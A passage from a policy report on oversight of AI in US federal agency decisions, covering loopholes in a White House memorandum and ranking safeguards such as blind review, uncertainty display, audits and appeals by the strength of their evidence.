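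Reclassification may correct a mistake, but it is also the easiest way to escape the rules. FedScoop had earlier found that agencies differed in how carefully they decided which uses were high-impact. An agency can say that a score was only one of several factors, even if staff almost always follow it. Justin Fox, who used ChatGPT to help cancel humanities grants, called its answers an "intermediary step". Under the memorandum, an agency could use the same description to argue that a chatbot was not the principal basis for a decision.

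Agencies can also grant waivers, which they must track and disclose, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. The memorandum excludes national security systems and does not cover state governments, which run unemployment insurance and food benefits. It also creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by an untested system cannot sue simply because the agency ignored the memorandum. Agencies have reported completing the required paperwork and procedures, which may or may not reduce errors.

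### Ranking the safeguards

This section ranks measures by how good the evidence is that they reduce wrong decisions. Controlled tests count for more than records of single cases, and a well-tested measure with disappointing results ranks as weak.

| Rank | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deciding before seeing the output | Controlled experiments with volunteers, but none with officials under a real caseload |
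| 2 | Showing uncertainty | Controlled experiments with the public, and a known risk when the system is confident and wrong |
| 3 | Linking outputs to evidence in the file | One trial with law students, which tested the links only as part of a larger tool |
| 4 | Sample audits and independent validation | No trials, but rechecks in Michigan found tens of thousands of wrong findings |
| 5 | Appeals | Case records of many individual corrections, which agencies often failed to extend to others |
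| 6 | Planted errors | Good for measuring attention, with only indirect evidence that they improve it |
| 7 | Training | Partial benefits with older automation |
| 8 | Testing before launch, logs, notice and power to suspend | Inquiries and judgments suggest where each might have helped, but no comparison shows how much |
| 9 | Opening every cited source | It must expose invented works if staff do it, but nobody has measured whether they do |
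| 10 | Explanations of the model's reasoning | Many tests, which mostly found no improvement or more trust in wrong answers |

Required review has no single place in the table because it ranges from a two-minute glance to a team discussion with the full records. The table also omits the four legal regimes because there is no evidence of how any of them affects errors.

An agency should not adopt the measures strictly in this order. Having reviewers decide before they see the system's output is expensive, and an agency that has never audited its system cannot know whether the expense is worthwhile. A 93-hour audit would show whether the error rate is 4% or 40%. If it is 4%, more careful review of doubtful files may be enough, but at 40% the agency should switch the system off, because no reviewer with a normal caseload will catch that many mistakes.
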